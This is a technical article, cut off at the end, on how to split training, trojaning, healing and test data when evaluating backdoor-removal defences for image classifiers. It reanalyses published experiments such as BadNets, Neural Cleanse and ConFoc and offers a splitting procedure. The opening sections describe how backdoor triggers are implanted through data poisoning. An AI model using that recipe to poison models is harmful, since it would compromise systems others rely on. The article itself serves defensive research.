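# Data splitting in backdoor-removal experiments: keeping training, trojaning, healing and test data apart

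## Backdoors, removal defences and the data each side uses

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a neural network acquires in training and that a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, switches on. Without the trigger the network works as its user expects. With the trigger it gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance, so that a face recognition system, for instance, takes anyone in a certain pair of sunglasses for one particular person. Many defences try to remove a backdoor from a network after training, by retraining or pruning it with a small collection of clean examples, the healing set. (Papers also call it the clean, base, reserved or holdout set.)

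To test a backdoor-removal defence, a researcher implants a backdoor, applies the defence and measures how much of the backdoor is left. The examples for all three steps often come from one public dataset, so the researcher has to decide which to use for the attack, which for the defence and which for the final test. That decision can affect the measured success of the defence.

### How an attacker implants a backdoor

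The standard recipe for inserting a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker copies a randomly chosen share *p* of the training images, puts the trigger on each copy and changes its label to the target class, which is the class the trigger is meant to produce. The attacker then adds these altered copies, called the trojaning set, to the training data and trains the network on the mixture. The network learns the ordinary task from the unaltered examples and learns to associate the trigger with the target class from the altered ones.

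Gu and colleagues put a backdoor in a detector of American road signs. The trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign, and the target class was the speed-limit sign. The network classified 90.3% of the stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested it on ordinary pictures would have had little reason to suspect it. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

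The size of the attack is usually stated as a poisoning rate. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, define it as

$$\alpha = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_p| + |D_b|}$$

where $D_p$ is the trojaning set and $D_b$ the rest of the training data. Rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the literature, according to Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all of them from nine leading conferences on AI and security.

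In some experiments, the attacker overwrites the original images instead of poisoning copies of them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who stamps the trigger on part of the training set and relabels those images. With a training set of 50,000 images and a *p* of 10%, an attacker who copies ends up with 55,000 images and a poisoning rate of about 9.1%, and the network also trains on the clean, correctly labelled original of every poisoned image. An attacker who overwrites has a poisoning rate of exactly 10%, and the network never trains on the clean originals of the 5,000 poisoned images. In clean-label attacks, the attacker adds the trigger to images that already belong to the target class and leaves the labels alone.

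### Measuring the attack and the removal

The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues compute it on test inputs from every class except the target. If the target class is speed-limit signs, a model that labels a triggered speed-limit sign as a speed-limit sign is correct, and counting that answer would give even a model with no backdoor a positive ASR. Even with this exclusion, zero is not the natural benchmark, because a model that guessed at random among the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, would assign about 10% of triggered images to the target class.

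A defence can lower the ASR by damaging the model as a whole, so experiments also need to report clean accuracy, the accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) saw this in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* when they applied an existing defence to a model trained on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The ASR fell from 99.18% to 9.08%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 97.69% to 15.19%. They attributed this to the defence's default preprocessing, which flips images at random. Flipping is harmless for photographs of animals but can change the meaning of a traffic sign.

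Even the two numbers together leave something out. Suppose that after a defence a model assigns 5% of triggered images to the target class, 60% to their true class and 35% to some other class. The attacker has lost control of the output, yet the trigger may still spoil more than a third of the answers, and neither ASR nor clean accuracy would reveal it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, therefore also report the accuracy on triggered inputs, the share that receive their true label (their term is robust accuracy). On the same triggered inputs,

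$$\text{ASR} + \text{accuracy on triggered inputs} \le 1,$$

and the distance from 1 is the share of inputs that end up in some third class. Wu and colleagues found that this distance grew with the number of classes in the dataset. It was smallest on CIFAR-10 and largest on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

Many defence papers don't meet this standard. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defence papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported the attack success rate (ASR), but only about 48% and 39% reported clean accuracy.

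### Removing a backdoor with clean data

Fine-tuning is the simplest defence: the defender continues the training of the suspect network for a while on the healing set, usually with a small learning rate, in the hope that the backdoor fades. It often survives. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, explain why. In the networks they studied, some neurons respond to the trigger and stay silent on clean inputs. Gradient descent changes the weights of a neuron only if some training input activates it, so clean examples can leave exactly the neurons that carry the backdoor as they were. In their tests fine-tuning cut the attack's success from 100% to 0% on a face recognition network, from 77% to 43.5% on a speech network, and only from 99.1% to 92.1% on a road-sign network. (The road-sign attack counted any wrong answer as a success, which makes the defender's task harder.)

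Pruning uses the same observation to remove the backdoor. The defender runs the healing examples through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. After each deletion the defender measures accuracy on the clean examples again, and stops when it falls below a set threshold. The healing set therefore affects both which neurons are deleted and how many. Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can evade pruning by training the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons. Their solution, fine-pruning, is to prune the network and then fine-tune it. This reduced the success rate of the ordinary attack on the speech network to 2%. But Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, later measured an average ASR of 67% after fine-pruning across six attacks. They suspected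 that the last convolutional layer of their network had too few neurons to separate the clean ones from the backdoored ones.

Li and colleagues' own method, neural attention distillation (NAD), uses the healing set twice. The defender first fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on it, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original backdoored network, the student, then trains on the same examples to predict their labels and to match the teacher's attention maps, which show for several layers how strongly each region of the image activates the network. Matching these maps trains the inner layers directly, whereas plain fine-tuning adjusts them only through the network's final output. With 5% of the clean training data, NAD lowered the average ASR from 99.04% to 7.22%, compared with 37.36% for fine-tuning alone, and reduced clean accuracy by less than three points. Any flaw in the healing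 set affects both the teacher's fine-tuning and the student's training.

Another family of defences reconstructs the trigger and then trains the network to ignore it. In Neural Cleanse, the defender searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign nearly all clean images to that class. A class that needs an abnormally small patch is probably the attacker's target, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger. Wang and colleagues then took a 10% sample of the clean training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images while keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network on the sample for one pass. On GTSRB, the ASR fell from 97.40% to 0.14%. The same procedure without the reconstructed trigger left it at 95.69%, but on two face recognition models with a different kind of backdoor, clean images alone reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to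 10.91% and 0%.

Zeng and colleagues' method, I-BAU, drops the class-by-class search and puts the whole task into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\| \le C}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here the $(x_i, y_i)$ are the *n* healing examples with their correct labels, $\theta$ are the weights of the network $f_\theta$, and *L* is the loss, which is high when the network is wrong. The inner step looks for the single perturbation $\delta$, of size at most *C*, that raises the loss most when added to all the healing examples at once, as a trigger would be. The outer step changes the weights so that the network classifies the examples correctly despite the perturbation. Alternating the two steps gave erratic results, so I-BAU also accounts for how the worst perturbation would shift as the weights change. Against the BadNets attack on GTSRB, it lowered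 the ASR from 99.18% to 3.32% and left clean accuracy slightly higher than before. The defender doesn't need to know the real trigger, but the search for a substitute depends entirely on the healing examples.

### Who holds which data

A backdoor-removal experiment uses data for four purposes: ordinary training, trojaning, healing and testing. The researcher holds all the data, but in practice it belongs to different people. Guo and colleagues distinguish two situations by how much of the training the attacker controls. In one, the attacker trains the network and the defender is a user who receives the finished model. In the other, the attacker only slips poisoned examples into a dataset, and the defender can be the trainer who collected it.

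| Data | User who downloads a finished model | Trainer who owns a suspect dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training examples | With the supplier of the model; usually out of the user's reach | With the trainer, mixed with poisoned examples |
| Trojaning set | With the attacker | With the trainer, who does not know which examples belong to it |
| Healing set | The user's own clean examples | A separately checked sample, or whatever part of the dataset passes inspection |
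| Clean test set | With the user | With the trainer |
| Triggered test set | With the attacker | With the attacker |

Outsourced training, the case Liu and colleagues had in mind, falls somewhere between the columns. The user sends a clean training set to a contractor and gets back a backdoored network. The user never holds the poisoned examples but still has the clean originals and a validation set that the contractor has never had.

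Most of the literature tries to help a defender who uses a finished model. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed work after training, and 33% work during it. According to the survey, a standard assumption in the field is that the defender has a clean holdout set of trusted examples "not used during training". The defender uses this one set both to measure clean accuracy and as a reference for spotting anomalies. In practice, many defences instead use clean examples from the training set. Abad and colleagues call this unrealistic for models shared on public repositories, and would prefer defences to use examples from the same distribution but outside the training set.

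### Leakage

In ordinary machine learning, leakage means that information about the test data is available during training. A well-known form occurs in medical imaging. A brain scan consists of many slices, and if a researcher pools the slices of all patients and divides them at random, slices of the same brain land in both the training and the test set. The network can then score well by recognising the patient, without having learned anything about the disease. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021) tested this by assigning the diagnoses at random, so that there was nothing to learn. With slices divided at random, the networks still reached 95% accuracy on the test set. When the researchers kept all of each person's slices on one side of the split, accuracy was 50%, which is chance level. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* (2026) found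 the same mechanism in recordings of brain activity. A classifier that had learned only to tell people apart, without access to their diagnoses, separated depressed from healthy subjects perfectly once the researchers looked up each person's diagnosis.

Experiments on backdoor removal can also leak in this way, if test images turn up in the healing set. They can leak in a second way if the defence receives information from the attacker's side. Leakage in these experiments is therefore better defined as any information that reaches the defence in the laboratory but would not reach it in the situation the result is meant to describe. Suppose an attacker overwrites 10% of a training set and the researcher then draws the healing set at random from the untouched version of the same data. About one healing example in ten will be the clean original of a poisoned image, so the defence will retrain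 the network on some of the pictures that carried the trigger, now without it and with their correct labels. A user who downloaded the model would not ordinarily have those originals, but a user who had outsourced the training would, and for that user the experiment might be fair.

When a paper reports that a defence reduced the ASR from 99% to 5%, the defence may work with the clean data a real defender is likely to have, or it may have needed examples that only the experimenter could supply. Readers can't tell which without knowing where the healing set came from.

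## The three-way split, step by step

The earliest backdoor experiments needed only two bodies of data. Gu and colleagues poisoned a training set and then measured errors on validation and test images that the attacker had never held. They had no defence to test, so they needed no healing set. Testing a removal defence requires a third body of data, and the researcher has to choose where to take it from. *ConFoc* (Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava, 2020) records that choice image by image. It tests its own defence against the BadNets attack on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, with separate training, trojaning and healing sets and equations that connect them. Later researchers can copy most of the design, and its weak points are easy to find because the description is so explicit.

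### Thirty images of every sign

The split depends on how the dataset was collected. For *Man vs. Computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues recorded about ten hours of video from a car on German roads and cut the traffic signs out of the frames. Each physical sign appeared in a sequence of frames, and they call the resulting set of images a track. Tracks ranged from about 5 to 250 images, depending largely on the car's speed. Neighbouring frames from a slow pass are nearly identical, and signs that drivers pass slowly, such as stop signs, would have been overrepresented. They therefore dropped every track with fewer than 30 images and kept 30 evenly spaced images from each of the others.

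The published training set has 39,209 images in 43 classes, one short of 30 images each for 1,307 signs. The 12,630 test images correspond to 30 images each of 421 other signs, and no sign has images in both sets. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, set this rule for the competition the dataset was built for. They split each class at random and kept each track, meaning all the images of one sign, together. They complained that earlier work had been unclear on this point. One study of about 36,000 Spanish signs balanced the classes in its random split but did not make clear whether pictures of one sign could end up in both sets. If they could, the split had the same fault as one that puts slices of one brain in both the training and the test set.

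### Cutting the sets

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava drew their test images from the official test set and cut everything else from the 39,209 training images.

They first moved 10% of the signs in each class into a validation set, keeping all 30 images of each sign together to prevent leakage between training and validation. They call the other 90% of the signs the base set, which they then divided by image. Of the 30 images of each sign, 3 went to the healing set, another 3 went to the trojaning set, and 24 remained.

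Let *R* be the remaining images, *J* the clean originals of the trojaning set, *J\** the copies of *J* with the trigger and the target label, and *H* the healing set. The two training sets are then

$$T_{\text{clean}} = R \cup J, \qquad T_{\text{poisoned}} = R \cup J \cup J^{*},$$

and the healing set has no image in common with either:

$$H \cap (R \cup J) = \varnothing .$$

Training on the first set produces an ordinary network, and training on the second produces a backdoored one. The trigger is a white square in the bottom right corner of the image, a tenth as wide as the image's shorter side. Every triggered copy is labeled as class 19, regardless of which sign it shows.

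| Set | Images per sign | Total, roughly | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining images, *R* | 24 | 28,200 | Training both networks |
| Clean originals, *J* | 3 | 3,500 | Training both networks |
| Triggered copies, *J\** | 3 | 3,500 | Training the backdoored network only |
| Healing set, *H* | 3 | 3,500 | The defence only |
| Validation set | 30, from other signs | 3,900 | Validation |

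The totals follow from about 1,176 signs in the base set and 131 in the validation set. They are approximate because a tenth of a class's signs is rarely a whole number.

For each sign, the backdoored network trains on 27 clean images and 3 triggered ones. The poisoning rate is therefore

$$\alpha = \frac{3}{3 + 27} = 10\%.$$

In Gu and colleagues' notation, where *p* is the share of clean training images that the attacker copies, the same attack has a *p* of 3/27, or 11.1%. The amount of clean data used for healing is similarly ambiguous. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava report healing sets of 10%, 6.66% and 3.33%, which match three, two and one of the 30 images of each sign. They describe these figures as percentages of the original training set, but the clean network trains on only 27 images per sign, which would make them 11.1%, 7.4% and 3.7%. The difference is small here, but it would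 be enough to confuse a comparison between two defences with similar results.

The healing and trojaning sets are deliberately the same size. Villarreal-Vasquez (2020) includes the same experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection and Security Deep Learning Methods Under Adversarial Situation*, and explains that the defence should work with no more clean images than the attacker used for the attack. This is a sensible rule for a fair comparison, but in practice the two numbers needn't match, since a user who downloads a model doesn't know how many images the attacker poisoned.

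The one inconsistency in the split is that it assigns whole signs to either training or validation but divides the base set by individual image. As a result, for each healing image, the clean training set contains 27 similar images of the same sign, including three that the attacker copied.

### Appended and replaced poison

The clean originals of the trojaning set stay in the training data because Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava follow Gu and colleagues' recipe, in which the attacker adds triggered copies and deletes nothing. Both networks therefore train on the same 27 clean images of each sign, and the comparison between them is easy to interpret because their data differ only in the triggered copies. The backdoored network trains on each trojaning image in two versions, one plain with its true label and one with a white square and the label 19. Since the two versions are otherwise the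 same, only the square can account for the change of label.

Other researchers replace the originals. In the BadNets experiments of *DHBE* (2023), which proposes a way to erase backdoors without any clean data, the attacker selects 300 training images outside the target class, puts the trigger on them and changes their labels. If Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava had done the same with their trojaning set, the poisoned training data would have been

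$$T_{\text{replaced}} = R \cup J^{*},$$

with the following counts.

| Per sign | Appended copies | Replaced originals |
|---|---|---|
| Clean training images | 27 | 24 |
| Triggered training images | 3 | 3 |
| All training images | 30 | 27 |
| Poisoning rate | 10% | 11.1% |
| Clean originals of poisoned images in training | 3 | 0 |

If the triggered copies replace the originals, the clean network has three more clean images per sign to learn from than the backdoored one. Any gap in clean accuracy could then come from the poison or from the missing images. Poisoning can still reduce clean accuracy when the copies are appended. Gu and colleagues also appended their copies in experiments on handwritten digits, and found that errors on clean images rose as the share of triggered images grew.

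Whether the attacker replaces images or appends copies also determines the proper control. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) compares each backdoored network with a "twin" trained identically, except that the unmodified original replaces every poisoned example. If the attacker replaced images, the twin trains on the ordinary dataset. If the attacker appended copies, the same definition would give the twin two plain copies of every trojaning image, so both networks would train on the same number of examples. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava's clean network lacks the extra copies, so it sees 27 images of a sign in each pass through the data, while the backdoored network sees 30. This mismatch is minor, but a researcher can easily remove it by adding the plain copies to the clean network's training data.

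In Xu and colleagues' BadNets runs on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10%, the clean twins were on average 2.06 points more accurate than the backdoored networks before any defence was applied. A researcher who attributed the whole difference in accuracy between a healed network and a clean one to the defence would therefore be including damage done by the attack.

Finally, a mistake in the split has different consequences under the two designs. Suppose a clean original from the trojaning set ends up in the healing set. If the attacker appended copies, the network has already trained on that picture with its correct label. If the attacker replaced the original, the network first trains on the correctly labelled picture during healing, and that picture directly contradicts what the network learned from the attacker's data.

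### What the defence does with the healing set

ConFoc, short for "content-focus", rests on the idea that a network should recognise the shapes in an image and ignore its colours and textures. The defender makes several versions of every healing image with the same content but different styles, then retrains the backdoored network on all of them with the correct labels.

To make a styled version *z* of a healing image *x*, the defender starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to reduce

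$$\lambda\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(F_j(x), F_j(z)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathrm{MSE}\big(G(F_i(b)),\, G(F_i(z))\big).$$

Here *b* is an unrelated picture that supplies the style, $F_i$ gives the activations at the *i*-th of five chosen layers of a standard image network, and MSE is the mean squared difference. *G* turns a layer's activations into a table of how strongly its channels activate together, which captures texture and discards position. The first term keeps the content of *z* close to that of *x*, as measured at layer *j*, and the sum brings the style of *z* closer to that of *b*. The weight λ balances the two. Using only the first term gives a plain "content image".

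For the largest healing set, six styles gave the best result. Each healing image appears in eight versions: the original, the content image and six styled ones. Three images of a sign therefore become 24, as many as there are in *R*. The new pictures are made only from healing images and a few style pictures, so they add nothing from the trojaning set. This holds only because the split came first. If the experimenters had generated styled versions of the whole base set and then divided the results at random, versions of a single photograph would have ended up in all three sets.

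### Results on the traffic signs

Before any defence, the backdoored network had a clean accuracy of 96.98%, an ASR of 93.81% and an accuracy on triggered inputs of 8.37%. The last two figures add up to more than 100%, which is impossible if both describe the same images. They would fit a test set of 430 images, ten per class, if the ASR was computed on the 420 images outside the target class and the accuracy on all 430. In that case, the network gave the target label to 394 of the 420 and the true label to the other 26. It also labelled the ten images in the target class, class 19, correctly, which brings the total to 36 correct out of 430, or 8.37%.

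Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava compared ConFoc with two other defences, plain retraining and Neural Cleanse, on the same healing sets. Plain retraining means fine-tuning on the healing images alone for several passes. For Neural Cleanse, they followed Wang and colleagues' procedure, which uses a single pass of training.

| Healing set | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on triggered inputs | ASR |
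|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 96.98% | 8.37% | 93.81% |
| 10% | ConFoc | 97.21% | 96.51% | 0.00% |
| 10% | Plain retraining | 96.98% | 96.51% | 0.00% |
| 10% | Neural Cleanse | 97.21% | 65.35% | 0.00% |
| 6.66% | ConFoc | 97.21% | 96.98% | 0.00% |
| 6.66% | Plain retraining | 96.28% | 94.42% | 0.00% |
| 6.66% | Neural Cleanse | 97.21% | 54.42% | 0.00% |
| 3.33% | ConFoc | 96.05% | 96.05% | 0.00% |
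| 3.33% | Plain retraining | 95.12% | 96.05% | 0.00% |
| 3.33% | Neural Cleanse | 97.21% | 58.84% | 3.33% |

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava believed they were the first to argue for reporting accuracy on triggered inputs alongside the other two measures, and the Neural Cleanse rows support their argument. With a 10% healing set, the white square no longer caused any sign to be classified as the target label, but about a third of the triggered signs were still misclassified.

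ConFoc's advantage over plain retraining is less clear. Retraining on the same images also brought the ASR to zero at every budget, and it matched ConFoc's accuracy on triggered inputs at 10% and 3.33%. At 6.66%, it classified 11 fewer of the 430 images correctly. For this attack, a few passes over one clean image per sign produced nearly all of the improvement, and the added styles contributed little.

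That is surprising because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean images hardly weakened the backdoor on the same dataset. But they trained for only one pass, while Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava trained for several and kept the best model, without saying which data they used to choose it. The length of training probably explains much of the difference. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava explain Neural Cleanse's weak results in their own table the same way, saying that BadNets changes the weights in every layer and one pass is too short to undo that. Their comparison is therefore partly between short and long training.

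Neural Cleanse also had an unusual advantage. The reconstructed trigger available for the BadNets attack did not work, so the experimenters gave the defence the real one. This leaked information from the attacker's side that a defender would not have. The leak helped a rival method, so it can't have inflated the case for ConFoc, but the Neural Cleanse results apply only to a defender who has reconstructed the trigger perfectly.

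Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava also applied ConFoc to a clean network. Its accuracy rose from 97.91% to 98.37%, a gain of two correctly classified test images. The defence evidently doesn't harm a clean network, which matters to a defender who can't tell whether a model is infected.

They tried six harder attacks with the same split. In one, the attacker knows the defence and applies to the triggered images one of the styles that the defender will use for healing. This gives the attacker information from the defender, which makes the test stricter. Another attack uses four different marks, each of which triggers the backdoor by itself. The attacker makes a separate set of triggered copies for each mark, so the 3 originals of a sign yield 12 copies, and the poisoning rate rises to 12/39, or about 31%. ConFoc reduced the ASR from between 80% and 100% to zero in all six cases, and accuracy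 on triggered inputs ended above 97%. They reported no results for plain retraining on these attacks, so it is unknown whether the styles were needed.

### The face recognition experiments

In the same paper's second set of experiments, the experimenters did not control the split. They used two backdoored versions of VGG-Face, a face recognition network, from the team that devised the Trojaning Attack. One version responds to a small square and the other to a watermark across the face.

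The Trojaning Attack doesn't need real training images. The attacker takes a trained network, synthesises an input for each class by adjusting pixels until the network assigns it to that class, designs a trigger that strongly activates chosen neurons, and retrains only the later layers. The trojaning set therefore consists of artificial images with no clean originals, so a healing set of real photographs can't overlap with it.

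For the face networks, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava chose 40 people whom the supplied networks recognised fairly reliably. For healing, they took 50 photographs of each person, 2,000 in total, from VGG-Face, the dataset used to train the original network. This was 5% of the thousand photographs per person in the dataset. They preferred frontal views and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand. They do not state whether the original network had trained on these particular photographs, but given their source, it very likely had trained on many of them. They also do not state that the 20 test images per person were different from the 50 healing images. They had strictly partitioned the traffic-sign data, but for the faces they specify only the size and origin of each set.

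All three defences left clean accuracy between 96% and 99%. The results below give accuracy on triggered inputs before the slash and ASR after it.

| Trigger | Healing set | ConFoc | Plain retraining | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square (2.73% / 99.73% before healing) | 5% | 96.75% / 0.53% | 92.45% / 0.94% | 97.27% / 0.27% |
| Square | 3.33% | 97.27% / 0.53% | 82.68% / 0.16% | 97.79% / 0.13% |
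| Square | 1.67% | 96.09% / 0.67% | 82.94% / 0.16% | 96.09% / 0.00% |
| Watermark (18.62% / 81.18% before healing) | 5% | 91.28% / 0.80% | 90.10% / 0.40% | 93.36% / 0.27% |
| Watermark | 3.33% | 92.32% / 0.13% | 92.19% / 1.73% | 92.45% / 0.00% |
| Watermark | 1.67% | 91.15% / 0.13% | 83.72% / 9.08% | 89.58% / 1.34% |

The defences rank in almost the reverse of their order on the traffic signs. Neural Cleanse equals or beats ConFoc on triggered inputs in five of the six rows, and plain retraining does much worse than both as the healing set shrinks. The watermark covers eyes and mouths, which limits how well any defence can do. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava attribute Neural Cleanse's improvement to the attack, which altered only the later layers, so one pass of training can repair them. This is plausible, but the experiments can't separate the attack's effect from that of two other changes: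 the traffic-sign network was healed with images it had never seen, while the face networks were probably healed with familiar ones, and the trojaning set went from real photographs to synthetic pictures.

Clean accuracy on the faces also rose during healing, from 91.15% to as much as 98.31% for the network with the square. Removing a backdoor does not obviously explain this gain, and when Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava applied ConFoc to the original VGG-Face network, which had no backdoor, accuracy rose by only 0.17%. Most likely, the attackers' retraining had made the networks worse at recognising these people, and further training on clean faces restored the lost accuracy. Xu and colleagues traced a related effect in BackdoorBench. For three of its sixteen attacks, the configuration never lowers the learning rate during training, so the networks start out less accurate than they could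 be, and fine-tuning appears to improve them. For WaNet, one of the three, the nearly unpoisoned twins gained 1.84 points on average from fine-tuning defences. After Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule, the twins lost 0.78 points instead. Without a clean control model, a reader would have credited the defence with a gain that came from the state of the network beforehand.

### A general procedure

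The traffic-sign design works for other datasets with few changes. The version below never splits a group between the defender's data and the attacker's, and it uses a separate seed for each random choice.

```
INPUT  examples, each with an id, a class and a group
       target class t, healing budget b, number of poisoned examples m
       separate seeds s_test, s_val, s_heal, s_troj

1. Put related examples into one group
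   (one sign, one person, near-duplicates, edited versions)

2. test := the official test set,
           or whole groups, drawn class by class with s_test
   pool := all examples whose group is not in test

3. val  := whole groups from pool, drawn class by class with s_val
   pool := pool - val

4. heal := whole groups from pool, drawn class by class with s_heal,
           until heal has b examples
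   pool := pool - heal

5. troj := m examples from pool outside class t, drawn with s_troj
   rest := pool - troj

6. clean_train    := rest + troj
   poisoned_train := rest + troj + triggered(troj)    if appending
                     rest + triggered(troj)           if replacing

7. Stop with an error if
     any two of test, val, heal, rest, troj share an id or a file hash,
     or any two of test, val, heal, clean_train share a group

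8. Save the ids in every set, the seeds and the dataset version

9. Only now augment, restyle or add triggers to test images
```

Grouping comes first because every later step relies on it. The Institut für Neuroinformatik, which hosts the GTSRB dataset, distributes the training images already sorted into tracks, with one physical sign to a track. But Stallkamp and colleagues shuffled the test images so that contestants couldn't infer a picture's class from its neighbours. A researcher who took a healing set from the test images would therefore have no ready way to keep pictures of the same sign together.

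Splitting by group can leave the healing set with little variety in small classes. The makers of GTSRB kept classes with as few as nine signs, and about a quarter of those signs went to the test set. A tenth of the signs in such a class is a single sign, so the healing set's only examples of the class would be 30 similar pictures of one object. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava split by image, which gave the healing set a few views of every sign in the base set. This improved variety but weakened the separation between the sets. A researcher can report results for both kinds of split, or set a minimum number of groups per class.

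The experimenter sets aside the test and validation sets first, so that no later decision about the attack or the defence can alter them. The healing set is drawn before the trojaning set because experimenters usually try several triggers and poisoning rates, and the healing set should stay the same across all of them. Smaller healing sets should be subsets of the largest one, so that a change in the result between the 5% and 1% healing sets reflects the amount of data, with less noise from a fresh draw.

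Separate seeds guard against two programming errors. If two steps restart a random number generator from the same seed and draw from the same list, they pick the same examples. If all steps share one continuous stream, changing the size of an early set shifts every later draw. Even with separate seeds, each set must be removed from the pool before the next is drawn to keep the sets disjoint. The check in step 7 confirms that they are, and it includes file hashes because a dataset can contain the same image under two ids.

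The procedure suits a user who has a finished model and some clean examples of their own. If the user outsourced the training and still has the original data, the researcher should instead draw the healing set from `clean_train` and report how many clean originals of poisoned examples it contains.

The clean control model trains with the same settings on `clean_train`, or on `clean_train` plus a second plain copy of `troj` if the attacker appended the poisoned images. BackdoorBench makes this awkward because it doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so Xu and colleagues usually trained their control models with ten poisoned images and kept a model only if its ASR stayed below 5%.

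### The procedure on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and an official test set of 10,000. The dataset doesn't define groups, so the researcher either searches for near-duplicates first or treats each image as its own group. The example partition below treats each image as its own group and uses a healing set of 5%, which Xu and colleagues call the standard budget.

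| Set | Images | By class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test set | 10,000 | 1,000 each |
| Triggered test set | 9,000 | 1,000 from each class except the target |
| Validation set | 2,500 | 250 each |
| Healing set | 2,500 | 250 each |
| Trojaning set | 4,500 | 500 from each class except the target |
| Remaining images | 40,500 | 4,500 of the target class, 4,000 of each other class |

The validation, healing, trojaning and remaining images add up to 50,000. The triggered test set consists of altered copies of the clean test images. The clean control model trains on the originals of the trojaning images and the remaining images, 45,000 in total.

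If the attacker appends the 4,500 triggered copies, the backdoored network trains on 49,500 images, and the poisoning rate is 4,500/49,500, or 9.1%. Reaching 10% this way would take 5,000 copies. If the attacker instead replaces the originals with the copies, the network trains on 45,000 images, and the poisoning rate is 10%. Its training set then has 4,000 correctly labelled images of each class other than the target, compared with 4,500 for the control model.

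For a budget of 1%, the defender uses a fixed subset of 500 healing images, 50 from each class. The 5% and 1% budgets are percentages of the full 50,000 images. As percentages of the 45,000 clean images that the control model trains on, they are 5.6% and 1.1%, so a paper should state which total it uses.

An experimenter who skipped the removal steps and drew 2,500 healing images and 4,500 trojaning images independently from all 50,000 would have, on average, 225 images in both sets. The training logs and accuracy figures would not show the overlap, but comparing the saved indices would.

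## Where published defences and benchmarks take their healing data

In the ConFoc traffic-sign experiment, the healing set was split from the training data before the attack and kept separate from the trojaning and test sets. BackdoorBench instead samples its healing data from the clean training set (as published, before any poisoning), so the sample can include the original versions of images that the attacker poisoned. Neural Cleanse uses the training set to search for triggers. *Fine-Pruning* describes a separate holdout but does not specify which images its experiments used.

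| Experiment | Source of the healing data | Size | Disjoint from the poisoned training data? | Disjoint from the reported test data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFoc, traffic signs | Training set, cut before poisoning | 3.33% to 10% | Yes | Yes |
| ConFoc, faces | Dataset that trained the original network | 50 photographs of each of 40 people | Yes, because the trojaning set was synthetic | Not stated |
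| Fine-pruning | Separate holdout in the threat model; not stated for the experiments | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Neural Cleanse, as tested with BadNets | Clean training data | Training set for the trigger search, 10% for retraining | No | Yes |
| Neural Cleanse, suggested alternative for the search | Official test set | "A small portion" | Yes | Only if the experimenter removes those images from the test |
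| BackdoorBench: fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse, ANP | Clean version of the training set | 5% | No, poisoned images are not excluded | Yes |

### A holdout the attacker never has

Liu and colleagues designed fine-pruning for a user who outsources training but holds back a validation set and later uses it for pruning. The contractor can alter the training data or set the weights by hand, but the validation examples can't overlap with the trojaning set because the user separated them before the attack.

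Liu and colleagues do not say how much data they used for fine-tuning in their experiments or where it came from. Their face dataset had 1,283 people with 100 images each, of which 90% went to training and the rest to testing. The speech dataset had 3,000 training and 1,684 test recordings, and the road-sign dataset had 6,889 training and 1,724 test images. They mention no third set. Their introduction describes fine-tuning as retraining on "a clean training dataset", which suggests that this step used training data.

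Whether the healing data came from the training set matters most in the road-sign experiment. The attacker appended a triggered copy of every training image, so the poisoning rate was 50%, and any healing image from the training set would be the clean original of a poisoned one. In the speech experiment, the attacker added 300 triggered recordings to the 3,000 clean ones. If each was made from a different training recording, about one in ten healing examples from the training set would be the clean original of a poisoned one.

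For the faces, Liu and colleagues chose 180 people at random and added the trigger sunglasses to their photographs, but did not say whether the unaltered photographs stayed in the training set. Many of them must have, because overwriting every training photograph of those people would have left the network with no correct examples of 14% of the people in the dataset, and it could hardly have reached its clean accuracy of 97.8%.

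Healing on the original training data would still be a fair test for a user who had outsourced the training.

### The clean version of the training set

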